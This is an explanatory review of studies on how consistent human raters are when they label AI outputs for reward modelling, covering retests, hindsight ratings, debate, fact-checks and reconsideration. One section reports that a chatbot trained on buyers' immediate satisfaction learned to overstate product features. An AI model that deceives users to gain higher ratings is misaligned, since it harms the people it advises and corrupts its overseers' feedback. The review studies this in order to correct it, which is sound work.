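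In 44 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, the prompt, the reply and the model were all identical. Ghafouri and colleagues classified most of these cases, which were mentioned earlier, as non-attitudes or constructed preferences. They attributed four others to mistakes. One rater, for example, gave scores of 47 and 1 to a reply that merely repeated the prompt, and probably hadn't read the reply the first time. The remaining case, about a political statement, looked like a genuine view that hadn't settled.

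Ghafouri and colleagues would handle each category differently. They would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight. For constructed preferences, they would improve how they ask the question, and for mistakes, they would fix the task or screen the raters. They would train on genuine preferences without these precautions.

The 44 cases cannot show how common non-attitudes are, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being inconsistent. They exclude, for example, any rater who gave the same greeting 70 points every time.

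Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 inconsistent ratings of generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, and treat this as evidence that the categories are meaningful. But the same researchers decided both which exchanges were generic and whether anyone could have a preference about them, so the two judgments were likely to match.

The scores may also have changed because the other replies on screen were different. PRISM participants rated replies in sets, with up to four at the start of a conversation and two at each later turn. Ghafouri and colleagues required the same prompt, reply and model, but not the same other replies in the set. Someone who uses the slider to rank four greetings could put the same greeting near the bottom of one set and at the top of another.

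Participants also had a reason to score strategically, since the model with the highest score continued the conversation. Anyone who wanted to talk to a different model could mark down a good greeting. So the rater who gave the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 points may have had no opinion about it, or she may have been comparing it with different replies each time. An experimenter could find out which by showing raters the whole set of replies again.

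### Inconsistent raters and harm

Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Nobody rated an identical prompt twice, so the researchers compared prompts with similar meanings. On three pairs they considered equivalent, 17 percent of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request worded differently.

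These results reflect changes in wording as well as repetition, so they aren't comparable with a plain retest. The overall figure for PluriHarms, 36 percent inconsistent, is even less comparable, because more than half of the observations behind it come from pairs in which the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful. For those pairs, a gap of 15 points could be a correct judgment.

They then compared raters with each other and found that the less consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half. The abstract attributes a shift of this size to filtering out inconsistent raters, but dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half the gap, or 6.6 points. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts.

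They conclude that inconsistency isn't neutral noise, because it goes along with more permissive judgments. That may be true, but the scale could produce the same pattern by itself. A rater who gives almost everything between 90 and 100 will rarely have two scores 15 points apart, so she will count as both consistent and strict, even if she barely reads the prompts.

The 18.6 percent should also be compared with the share of verdicts that change when the same number of raters are removed at random, because removing any large group will overturn some close verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would lead to a better reward model.

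### Choosing between two replies, three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest of ordinary preference labels. Participants compared two replies to questions from their own ChatGPT history. One reply drew on stored information about the participant, such as their occupation or recent life events, and the other did not. Three days later, ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 of them, or 68 percent, the figure used as an example in the previous section.

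Participants preferred the same reply again in 34 of 46 comparisons (73.9 percent) when they had originally called it "much better", and in 17 of 29 (58.6 percent) when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers therefore tested their reward model only on the strong preferences.

This sample is too small to establish that stronger preferences are steadier, although that would make sense. Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, a difference at least this large would appear by chance about one time in six, and they are not fully independent because they come from only ten people. Even assuming independence, the true overall rate could be anywhere from 57 to 78 percent.

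Participants could also answer that the two replies were about the same. Someone who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted as inconsistent, even though she hadn't come to prefer the other reply. The rate of switching from one reply to the other may therefore be lower than 32 percent.

A retest can also indicate how well any reward model could do. The researchers' model predicted 72.8 percent of the strong preferences, while the raters matched their own strong preferences only 73.9 percent of the time. Suppose, ignoring ties, that the raters had fixed preferences on some pairs and chose at random on the rest. Then no model could be expected to do better than about 74 percent, and this one would be close to the limit. If they instead leaned equally strongly toward one option in every pair, a model that knew which option they favored could reach 85 percent.

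### Comparing the retests

| Study | Task | Time between answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boerstler and colleagues, larger study | Choose between two patients | Up to two weeks | Flip rate of 2% or less on easy pairs, about 20% on contested pairs |
| Keswani and colleagues | Choose between two patients | Up to about eight days on average | Flip rate of 6–12% at the steady end, 20–40% at the unsteady end |
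| Ghafouri and colleagues, PRISM | Score a chatbot reply from 1 to 100 | Probably minutes | 20% of similar pairs at least 15 points apart |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Choose between two chatbot replies | Three days | 32% no longer preferred the same reply |

The most reliable finding is that how often people change their answers depends on the comparison. The same 52 people almost never changed their answer about one pair of patients, but changed it about a fifth of the time on another. No figure in the table is therefore a flip rate for human raters in general. To find out how stable a set of labels is, a developer has to repeat a sample of the comparisons that produced it.

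Greetings are very easy to understand, but some raters still gave them wildly different scores. Scoring a polite greeting resembles a close call in that the rater has no particular reason to choose 60 over 80, whereas the easy kidney pairs were easy because one patient was clearly the better choice.

The answer format also affects how consistent raters appear. Two random answers to a choice between A and B match half the time, while two random scores on a 100-point slider are less than 15 points apart only about 27 percent of the time. On a five-point scale, two random ratings are within one point of each other 52 percent of the time, so counting a one-point difference as consistent is a weak test.

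None of these retests lasted longer than about two weeks, so they couldn't measure slower changes. Longer retests are feasible, since Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) persuaded 530 of the original PRISM participants to return after two years for *PRISM-X*. The participants judged new models, so the results aren't a retest, but asking them to judge a few of the old replies again would have provided one.

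### Why the reasons stay hidden

Someone who gives different answers to a close call may be indifferent between the options. Boerstler and colleagues note that a person who considers two patients equally deserving could choose a different one each time while following a stable rule. Her answers would not be mistaken, although the patients would presumably want the decision to be less arbitrary.

A rater may also read the question slightly differently each time, as in Achen's model. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had eight people rate how similar pairs of chatbot replies were overall, then rate the same pairs for similarity of meaning and similarity of form. Both were related to the overall rating, but similarity of meaning was related much more strongly. A rater who paid more attention to form the second time could change her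 overall rating without changing her view of either the meaning or the form. Researchers who repeated only the overall question would see that her rating had changed but couldn't tell why.

Keswani and colleagues asked participants who had completed all five sessions how much each fact about a patient had influenced them. The people with the steadiest answers described their choices less accurately than the others. They said that many facts had mattered, but their choices depended mostly on a few. The evidence for this is borderline, and the difference disappeared when the researchers compared rankings of the facts instead of scores. If the finding holds up, some people reliably make choices that don't fit their own account of what matters, and they might want to change those choices if someone pointed out the mismatch.

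## Experiments that show raters new facts or outcomes

As part of a project on training chatbots, Liang and colleagues asked buyers to rate a chatbot again once the buyers had new information. The project starts by distinguishing two ways of valuing advice.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

The foresight value of a conversation is the utility the buyer expects from it, given what she now believes. Write s for a possible state of the world, such as which televisions have 8K. Write U(s) for the utility she would get in that state, and b(s) for the probability she gives it after talking to the chatbot. Then

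foresight value = sum over all s of b(s) × U(s)

Hindsight value replaces her beliefs with probabilities P(s) that don't depend on what the chatbot told her:

hindsight value = sum over all s of P(s) × U(s)

An experimenter can wait to see what happens, or have a language model simulate the outcome without reading the conversation. If a chatbot advises someone buying a television, its words still affect which one she chooses, but not what that television turns out to be like.

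Liang and colleagues score a purchase at −1 if it lacks the required feature. If it has the feature, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1. Buying nothing scores 0.

Suppose none of the three televisions has 8K, but a false reply leaves the buyer 90 percent sure that the cheapest one does. Its foresight value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1), or 0.8. After an honest reply she buys nothing, which has a value of 0. In hindsight, the honest reply is still worth 0, but the false one is worth −1. If these values are the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula, she will prefer the false reply 69 percent of the time before she learns the truth and 27 percent afterwards.

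### How false promises earn reward

Training can teach a chatbot to deceive buyers even if nobody designs it to. During training, some of its replies overstate what a product can do. These replies make the buyer more confident that the product does what she hopes, so she rates them higher, and the chatbot starts the next round of training overstating more often. Her ratings never correct this because she gives them before she tries the product.

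Liang and colleagues showed this with simulated buyers, played by the large language model Llama-3.1-70B. They trained a smaller model, Llama-2-7b, on the simulated buyers' immediate judgments. Satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while average utility fell to −0.71. Since no purchase can score below −1, at least 71 percent of the simulated buyers must have bought something without the feature they required.

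The researchers then had the simulated buyers judge the chatbot only after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Training on these judgments produced lower satisfaction (0.41) but raised utility to 0.18. Immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility when the chatbot recommended restaurants or online courses.

### How buyers changed their ratings

For the human study, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people online and assigned 20 to each of ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half used one trained on hindsight feedback. Each participant had one requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask about it and about prices. They decided whether to buy, then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

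Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The regret rate is how often they regretted the purchase.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |
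| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The two chatbots received almost identical first ratings, so a developer who asked raters only once would have concluded that the chatbots were equally good. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the first ratings also had no significant correlation with true utility, so satisfied customers were apparently no better served than dissatisfied ones.

The second ratings were also more spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.55 compared with 0.94 for the first. This would make sense if some buyers learned they had the right product and others learned they didn't. So the average drop of 1.09 points probably combines little change for some buyers with a much larger drop for others.

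### What the shopping experiment leaves open

Every group that gave a second rating had a chance to learn an outcome first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the news from the effect of asking again. The group with the hindsight-trained chatbot is a partial check because its average rating barely moved. But most buyers in that group probably received good news, which could have hidden a small drop caused by repetition.

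People who bought nothing also gave a second rating, without having learned anything new. Comparing their two ratings would roughly show how much ratings change without new information, but people who decline to buy may differ from those who do.

The second question may also have measured something different. Liang and colleagues describe it as a measure of long-term satisfaction, and some buyers may have rated the television instead of the chatbot's advice. In this experiment, a disappointing television usually meant bad advice, because the chatbot had access to the product details and could have reported them correctly. Where outcomes depend on luck, raters could mark down sound advice because of an unlucky result.

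The human participants tested the chatbots but did not provide the feedback used to train them. To check their simulated judge, Liang and colleagues had 30 people evaluate each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the judge in all ten. This is encouraging, but with so few scenarios, the result is also compatible with a true agreement rate of about 70 percent. The majority votes also don't show how many individuals disagreed.

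The experiment also tested only one kind of shallow preference. The researchers assigned each buyer a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and then corrected a fact about whether the product met it. Buyers didn't have to reconsider whether 8K was worth wanting, and the product's actual resolution was not open to dispute. Most questions about AI outputs can't be settled by checking a product list, so developers would have to rely on advisers and fact-checks that are sometimes wrong.

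### One adviser or two

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested how arguments from a language model affect raters' judgements. They asked 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, whether specific factual claims about the disease were true. The participants then read the model's arguments, asked it questions over three rounds and answered again.

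In one version, a single AI adviser argued for a side chosen at random, so it was wrong about half the time. In the other, two advisers debated each other. The advisers could cite reference sources in both versions. Each version had 448 sessions, and the reported percentages work out to roughly these numbers:

| | One adviser | Two opposing advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that changed | 164 | 117 |
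| Changed from wrong to right | 79 | 74 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 85 | 43 |
| Accuracy before and after | 61.4% to 60.0% | 63.2% to 70.1% |

The single adviser changed more answers than the debate did, without making them more accurate. It corrected slightly more errors but introduced about twice as many new ones. A researcher who judged the two methods by how many answers changed would have chosen the less accurate method.

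The results for the single adviser also show how readily people accept bad arguments:

| Rater's first answer | Adviser's argument | Share who changed their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Against it | 74.7% |
| Right | Against it | 50.7% |
| Wrong | For it | 18.9% |
| Right | For it | 10.4% |

Participants responded more to the truth than to falsehood, but half of those who were right at first gave up their correct answer. When the adviser disagreed, accuracy fell because most of the first answers it disputed were correct and many participants gave in. Rahman and colleagues suggest that disagreement with the adviser often provoked resistance, but these figures point to participants yielding too readily.

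Real advisers would usually try to be right. If people responded in the same way to an adviser that was right 90 percent of the time, their accuracy would rise from 61 percent to about 79 percent. Always copying the adviser would raise it to 90 percent.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between AIs and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after the debate. With a single adviser instead, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

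The 16-point rise may exaggerate the effect of debate, because that group started unusually low, while the other groups began at about 51 percent. If some participants had guessed and been unlucky, their accuracy would have tended to rise when they answered again, even without a debate. Another group read debates and then discussed them with other people, and its accuracy rose from 52 to 63 percent before the discussion began. That 11-point gain is probably a better estimate of the effect, although it did not remain statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

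Carro and colleagues also checked whether a debate about one claim improved answers to a related claim. For example, a participant might read a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft, then answer a question about an accident involving one. Accuracy on these related questions was 58.4 percent after the debate, with an uncertainty range of 49 to 67 percent. The researchers take the similar scores on the two kinds of question as a sign that the benefit carries over. The estimates are too imprecise to tell whether participants had revised a general belief or only learned the answer to one question.

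### How often people follow a wrong suggestion

People may change their answer because an AI disagrees with them, without examining its reasons. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict from grades and other records whether university students would drop out. Participants made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Some also saw an explanation as text, a chart or highlighted data.

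When the AI disagreed with their first choice, participants switched 42.9 percent of the time (48 percent when the AI was right and 34 percent when it was wrong). Their overall accuracy rose from 65.5 to 72.3 percent, about what they would have scored by always copying the AI, which was 73 percent accurate.

Text explanations persuaded people with no experience of AI, whether or not the AI's suggestion was correct. These participants switched in 76.7 percent of cases when the AI was right and 73.3 percent when it was wrong. In 44.8 percent of cases, participants looked at the explanation for less than five seconds. Most people who faced an attention test hidden in an explanation missed it, but the AI had agreed with their first choice on that task, so they had little reason to read on.

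When the AI agreed with them, participants switched only 0.68 percent of the time. This suggests that few of the other switches were random, since the second choice came immediately after the first. But agreement also gives people a reason to keep their answer, so this isn't the same as simply asking them again.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes a design in which participants make a financial decision, then see either advice from an AI system or only the message "No advice available." They can then confirm or change their choice. The message adds no information about the decision, although some people might take it as a sign that the question is hard. The form also fills in their first choice, which makes keeping it the easiest option and could reduce how often people change their answers.

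### Evidence without a verdict

A fact-check can give a rater a verdict, the evidence behind it, or both. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared these options on the kind of work raters do for developers. Participants judged whether individual sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model, were factually accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Different groups of raters saw different parts of this output.

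The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the assistant was unsure. Its verdicts were right on about 60 percent of them, while raters without help averaged 69.3 percent. Showing raters only the search results and quotations raised their accuracy to 73.3 percent. No other form of help produced a significant improvement.

Dividing the sentences by whether the assistant's verdict was right helps explain why. Where the verdict was right, seeing only search results and quotations raised raters' accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent. Where it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0 percent with this evidence and 61.5 percent without help, so the evidence did no detectable harm. Raters who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict reached 86 percent when the assistant was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

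Raters had become more skilled by a later round, when unaided raters got 82.7 percent of the full set of sentences right, up from 75.1 percent at the start. A fact-check adds little if raters would have found the same facts themselves. Evidence no longer helped them significantly on the difficult sentences, and showing them the assistant's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

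Jain and colleagues compared people who had help with people who didn't. Nobody rated a sentence both before and after seeing the evidence, so the experiment resembles the information-first group in the three-group design and can't show how people who had already answered would respond to the evidence.

Raters also have to look at the evidence for it to help. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to rely on an AI system's verdicts about public claims or do more research. Participants could open two source documents on the same screen, and they overwhelmingly named this evidence the most useful information. They consulted it less when the system also gave a written explanation, but returned to it when the explanation seemed flawed or insufficient.

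Easy access to the sources probably mattered. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people clicked on at least one linked source only 22 to 28 percent of the time. Warren's team also removed the sources' names to keep familiarity from influencing participants, but participants still tried to work out how reliable the sources were. Removing source names may make it harder for raters to recognise bad evidence.

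### Written criticism

Criticism can help raters find real faults they wouldn't have thought to look for. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes earlier work in which evaluators found about 50 percent more flaws in summaries when they saw criticism written by a language model. This result doesn't show how often the evaluators changed their overall judgment, because a summary may still be better than the alternative even with the extra flaws.

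A later system, CriticGPT, criticised AI outputs better than individual people did. But Jain and colleagues report that people working with it did no better than it did alone. If the critic is better than the rater, the rater's contribution depends on recognising when the critic is wrong.

Criticism from AI still needs checking, even with recent models. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. They judged 92.3 percent of the top-rated human reviewers' criticisms to be correct. The rates for three AI reviewers were 6 to 10 percentage points lower, so roughly one AI criticism in six was wrong. The AI reviewers also raised more significant issues, so their criticism is hard to dismiss, but their mistakes could be more damaging.

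One possible safeguard is to have someone criticise the criticism. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested this on mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam. People were right 53.1 percent of the time when judging an AI's answers and 56.3 percent of the time when judging the AI's criticism of answers. That gain of about three points is small for an extra round of work, and it might disappear with different questions or models.

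### When the information is wrong or incomplete

New information reveals a shallow preference when it corrects the belief the preference depends on. The television buyer needs to hear about the resolution, so an accurate note about the screen size won't help. She also needs a reason to believe the correction, such as a quotation from the manufacturer's specifications that she can check. If she is given only a verdict, she may simply copy it.

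A false correction can replace a sound judgment with a shallow one. The people in Rahman and colleagues' experiment who gave up correct answers would presumably change back if they learned the truth. A developer who automatically trained a model on their second answers would train it on the adviser's mistakes.

Errors in reported outcomes do less damage when they don't depend on what the chatbot said. Suppose a buyer gives a chatbot 1 point if, according to a report, her purchase meets her requirement, and −1 if it doesn't. The report is wrong 20 percent of the time, whatever the chatbot told her. The score then averages 0.6 for a suitable purchase and −0.6 for an unsuitable one. The errors shrink the gap between the two scores, but training still favours the chatbot that helps people buy the right product.

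Liang and colleagues also tried simulating outcomes with a smaller, less accurate model. The resulting chatbot had an average utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the larger model and −0.71 with training on immediate feedback. Inaccurate hindsight was still much better than none, but this depends on the errors being unrelated to the chatbot's claims. If the model that writes the fact-check sees the chatbot's confident answer and treats it as true, training will again reward false promises.

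Hindsight can also come too early. A buyer who gives her second rating on the first evening knows the resolution but not whether the television will fail within a year. Liang and colleagues put a limit on this error. If they observe N steps after the conversation, the difference in value between two chatbots can be wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards at each step, and γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. If γ is 0.9 and the rewards differ by at most 1, the limit is about 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty. The formula covers only outcomes after the observation ends, and assumes that the experimenter sees the earlier ones correctly.

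An accurate report on a purchase can still leave out a fact that could change the buyer's rating. In one of Liang and colleagues' simulations, a buyer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but a chatbot trained on hindsight feedback mentioned only the more expensive one, and the buyer chose it. A report on that dishwasher would confirm that it had adjustable racks, so she would have no reason to lower her rating. To learn that she had overpaid by $180, she would need information about the cheaper one.

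## Experiments that ask people to reconsider

The dishwasher buyer lacked a fact she needed. Some raters have the facts but answer too quickly, or apply a standard they would reject if they noticed they were using it. Experiments on reconsideration give people more time, present them with arguments, or show them their own contradictions, then let them answer again. Researchers have no product list to check these answers against, so they need another reason to trust the second answer more than the first.

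### A second look at questions with right answers

In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), Tao, Friedland and colleagues avoided this problem by using tasks with right answers. In one task, people read a film review and estimated the score from 1 to 10 that its writer had given. In another, they saw a mathematics question with a possibly wrong answer already selected, and picked the reasoning that best explained that answer. In a second round, they saw the task again with an earlier answer, their own or someone else's, and could keep or revise it.

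People's average squared error on the film reviews fell from 2.431 to 1.997, so a typical error shrank from about 1.56 points to 1.41. Their accuracy on the mathematics task rose from 83 to 88 percent. All five language models in the main comparison got worse at the film reviews, and their mathematics scores barely changed.

Tao and colleagues argue that a model gains nothing from rereading its own answer because that answer contains no new information about the correct answer. The argument is weaker for people, because someone who skimmed a review can notice something she missed when she rereads it.

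The human results don't show how much people gained in this way, because the main figures don't separate people who saw their own answer from those who saw someone else's. The figures for agreement between raters explicitly combine the two. Another person's answer is new information, and a rater can improve just by copying a better one. Tao and colleagues report that people revised other people's answers more often than their own.

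The accuracy of the majority verdict on the mathematics questions improved even more, from 90.3 to 97.6 percent. But the second round had about twice as many answers per question, and a larger vote is usually more accurate even if no individual has improved.

The study also reports no retest in which people answered again without seeing an earlier answer, though the researchers ran one for the models. Some of the human improvement could therefore have come from practice. The instructions told raters to agree or disagree with the earlier answer, which may also have encouraged changes. When the researchers told the models to revise only if they found a specific error, the models revised far less often.

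Even a clear improvement on these tasks would show better accuracy, not truer preferences. The film task has a right answer because the reviewer gave a score, and raters aren't asked whether they would like the film.

### Arguments for and against a rule

When a question has no right answer, a researcher can check a person's choice against a rule the person accepts. Economists have done this mostly with gambles, because of a disagreement in the 1950s between the statistician Leonard Savage and the economist Maurice Allais.

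In Allais's best-known problem, people first choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many people take the certain million. The second choice is between an 11 percent chance of $1 million and a 10 percent chance of $5 million, and many of the same people take the 10 percent chance of $5 million.

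The second problem removes an 89 percent chance of $1 million from both options in the first. According to the independence axiom, anything the two options share should not affect the choice, so someone who takes the certain million should also take the 11 percent chance. Savage himself made the inconsistent choices, then reversed one and wrote that he had corrected an error. Allais thought the original choices were reasonable.

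In 1974, Slovic and Tversky presented the disagreement to other people. In their first experiment, 29 people made hypothetical choices, read an argument for the choices they had not made, and chose again. The most common pattern was still to violate the axiom.

Their second experiment gave people arguments for both sides before they chose. According to *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020), participants rated the argument against the axiom as more convincing, yet on Allais's problem most of them chose as the axiom requires. It is hard to say which response expresses their considered preference, because people can find an argument convincing without acting on it, or follow a rule they can't defend.

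Other experiments of this kind also gave mixed results. In 1968 MacCrimmon discussed several such rules with business executives for about half an hour, and most of their choices ended up consistent with the rules. Later researchers worried that he had steered the executives. In a 2017 experiment, Eli taught people the independence axiom, a rule based on Allais's reasoning, and a third rule that conflicted with both. Among those who understood all three, the largest group chose as Allais would have expected.

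Part of the difficulty is that the researcher writes the arguments. A researcher who writes a strong argument for the axiom and a weak one against it will probably find that people accept the axiom, and there is no obvious way to make the two arguments equally strong.

### Changing either the choice or the rule

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) gave people no arguments and let them contradict themselves. They asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates, to consider six rules, including the independence axiom and transitivity (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C). Participants could have a rule determine a later choice, with real money at stake, or make the choice themselves. For any given rule, about 85 percent were willing to use it.

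Participants then chose between lotteries that the researchers had picked because people often break the rules on them. Those who had endorsed a rule broke it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had not, a difference that could be due to chance.

Finally, each participant saw the rules she had endorsed next to her choices that broke them. She could change those choices, drop a rule, do both, or leave the conflict unresolved.

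Suppose a rater says that an accurate reply should always beat a friendlier inaccurate one, then picks a friendly reply that gets a date wrong. If she changes her choice when she sees the conflict, her first label was a mistake by her own standard. She might instead decide that the rule was too strict, because a trivial error shouldn't outweigh everything else. She would then keep her label and revise the rule. If the researcher let her change only the label, she couldn't correct the rule, and she might change a label she agreed with just to remove the conflict.

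Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 percent of conflicts, and dropped the rule and kept their choices in 13 percent. They therefore kept the rule in nearly four out of five of the conflicts they resolved.

Letting participants change either the rule or their choices doesn't remove the pressure to be consistent, because either change resolves the conflict. Participants might also trust any rule a researcher shows them. To test for this trust, Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposite of each rule, such as one requiring anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer C to A. Only about 10 percent of participants endorsed any given opposite rule, and those who did had the same opportunity to resolve conflicts with it.

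| | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six rules, laboratory | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Their opposites, laboratory | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |
| Independence axiom, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
| Its opposite, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

In the laboratory, people changed their choices to fit an unappealing rule 20 percent of the time. If people go along with any rule that often, about 27 of the 47 points reflect the appeal of the real rules. This estimate is rough because people who endorse an absurd rule may have misunderstood it. Nielsen and Rehbeck partly addressed this problem by looking only at people who had endorsed both a rule and its opposite. These people changed their choices to fit the real rule in 40 percent of conflicts and to fit its opposite in 19 percent.

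The online results are less encouraging. Nielsen and Rehbeck asked 500 people about the independence axiom and its opposite. Whichever rule people had endorsed, they resolved conflicts between it and their choices in almost the same way. The researchers suggest that online participants were less attentive and that the axiom is hard to understand. Either could be true. If the study hadn't tested the opposite rule, the 31 percent who changed their choices to fit the axiom would have looked like fairly good evidence that their original choices were mistakes, but under either explanation they are poor evidence of that.

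Among online participants who scored below average on a test of reflection, which measures how well people resist tempting wrong answers, 36 percent changed their choices to fit the axiom and 17 percent dropped the axiom. Those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either. People who changed their choices made their first click after 28 seconds, compared with 41 for those who dropped the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that speed can indicate a strong preference, but it could equally indicate that people were deferring to the rule.

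One of the six rules resembles a plain retest, since it requires anyone who picks A over B to do so every time. Participants who had endorsed this rule and then broken it changed their answers to match in 79 percent of 52 cases. They evidently thought one of their answers was wrong, but the match does not show which one, and someone with no preference could make the answers match by picking either one.

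People left a third of conflicts unresolved. Some may have rejected the idea that a rule has to apply everywhere, but tiredness was probably also a reason. In a version of the experiment where choosing for themselves cost $1, people left 33 percent of their first conflicts unresolved and 65 percent of their last.

### Reconsidered retirement plans

Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 Cornell University students to choose between hypothetical retirement investments. They presented the same choice in several formats, without stating a rule. One format might offer a 50 percent chance of reaching a second 50 percent chance at a high income, while another would offer the equivalent 25 percent chance of that income.

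When a student's answers in two formats conflicted, the student saw both on screen and was asked whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices. Students could change either answer to match the other, keep both, or swap both. They made the answers consistent 46 percent of the time.

The researchers also showed students pairs of answers that already agreed and asked the same question. Students made these inconsistent only 1.9 percent of the time, so an invitation to reconsider does not by itself make people change their answers. But students whose answers conflict may also feel that the researcher has caught them in a contradiction, and this comparison does not test the effect of that pressure.

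Of these students, 237 came back two to four weeks later and repeated the whole procedure. At the start of the first session, their answers conflicted between formats in 22.4 percent of the cases where they could have. By the end of the second session, that share had fallen to 8.4 percent.

That decline does not show that the students had found out what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues argue that random revisions would not usually reduce the total, because fixing one conflict can create another. But suppose a researcher compares each format with the next, and a student picks the safe plan in the first two formats and the risky plan in the third. Changing her third answer removes the conflict, while changing her second moves it to the first pair. When each answer in one format corresponds to exactly one answer in the next, as it does here, resolving conflicts at random can lower the total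 but never raise it.

A better test is whether students ended both sessions with the same choices. Someone who resolves her inconsistencies at random will be consistent within each session, but may choose the safe plan in March and the risky one in April. Benjamin and colleagues found that 68.1 percent of first answers matched across the two sessions, compared with 72.2 percent of final answers. For students who saw the same amounts of money both times, 72.5 percent of first answers and 77.7 percent of final answers matched.

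The increase is too large to be chance, so reconsidering did make students' choices more stable. But it was small compared with the drop in conflicts, and more than a fifth of the final choices still differed between sessions even when the amounts were the same. A developer who treated a student's reconsidered choices as her settled preferences would often have found her choosing differently a few weeks later.

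### Deliberative polls and chatbot interviews

Some questions depend on values that people rarely examine on their own. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, in which organisers survey a representative sample of the public on an issue. Participants then read balanced briefing material, discuss the issue in moderated small groups, question experts and take the survey again. A control group takes the same surveys without deliberating.

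In 2019, more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing five national issues at a deliberative poll called America in One Room. Compared with a control group, the Democrats and Republicans who attended moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals.

That comparison can't show which part of the weekend mattered. Participants learned facts, heard objections and met people they disagreed with, so a deliberative poll combines an informed re-query with a reflective one. Group discussion also makes people's answers less independent of each other. To isolate the effect of reflection, organisers would need another group that read the same briefing and heard the same experts but had no discussion.

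For AI training, a chatbot could guide each rater through the reflection individually. It might point out that a rater praised one reply for being brief and another for being thorough, and ask her why. She could answer that she wants short replies to factual questions and long ones to medical questions. A developer could then use this standard to interpret her labels or to judge outputs she has never seen.

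Such an interview has the same weakness as the written arguments, because the chatbot chooses which inconsistencies to raise and how to describe them. A rater who had no particular reason for her two verdicts might accept the first plausible reason the chatbot offered.

### Did reflection find the preference or create it?

When someone changes her answer after reflecting, she may have uncovered a preference she already had. She may also have formed a new one, as Slovic's account of constructed preferences suggests, or given the answer she thought the researcher wanted.

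Benjamin and colleagues asked many of their students why they had revised their answers. In 45.7 percent of cases, students said they had made a mistake the first time, which fits the idea that they had a preference all along. In another 38.4 percent, they said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. The researchers count both replies as support for making the same choice in both formats, since the second suggests that deliberation helped students understand their preferences. The second reply could also literally mean that the experiment changed those preferences.

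Only about 1 percent of the reasons for revising mentioned what the experimenters wanted, compared with 3 percent of the reasons for keeping a conflict. This is weak evidence that the students weren't revising to please the experimenters, because someone doing that is unlikely to admit it. The answers they didn't change are stronger evidence. The students were about as likely at the end as at the start (14.2 percent compared with 13.9) to let a choice between two later investments depend on whether they had earlier turned down a safe one. Students who only wanted to appear consistent would have changed these answers too.

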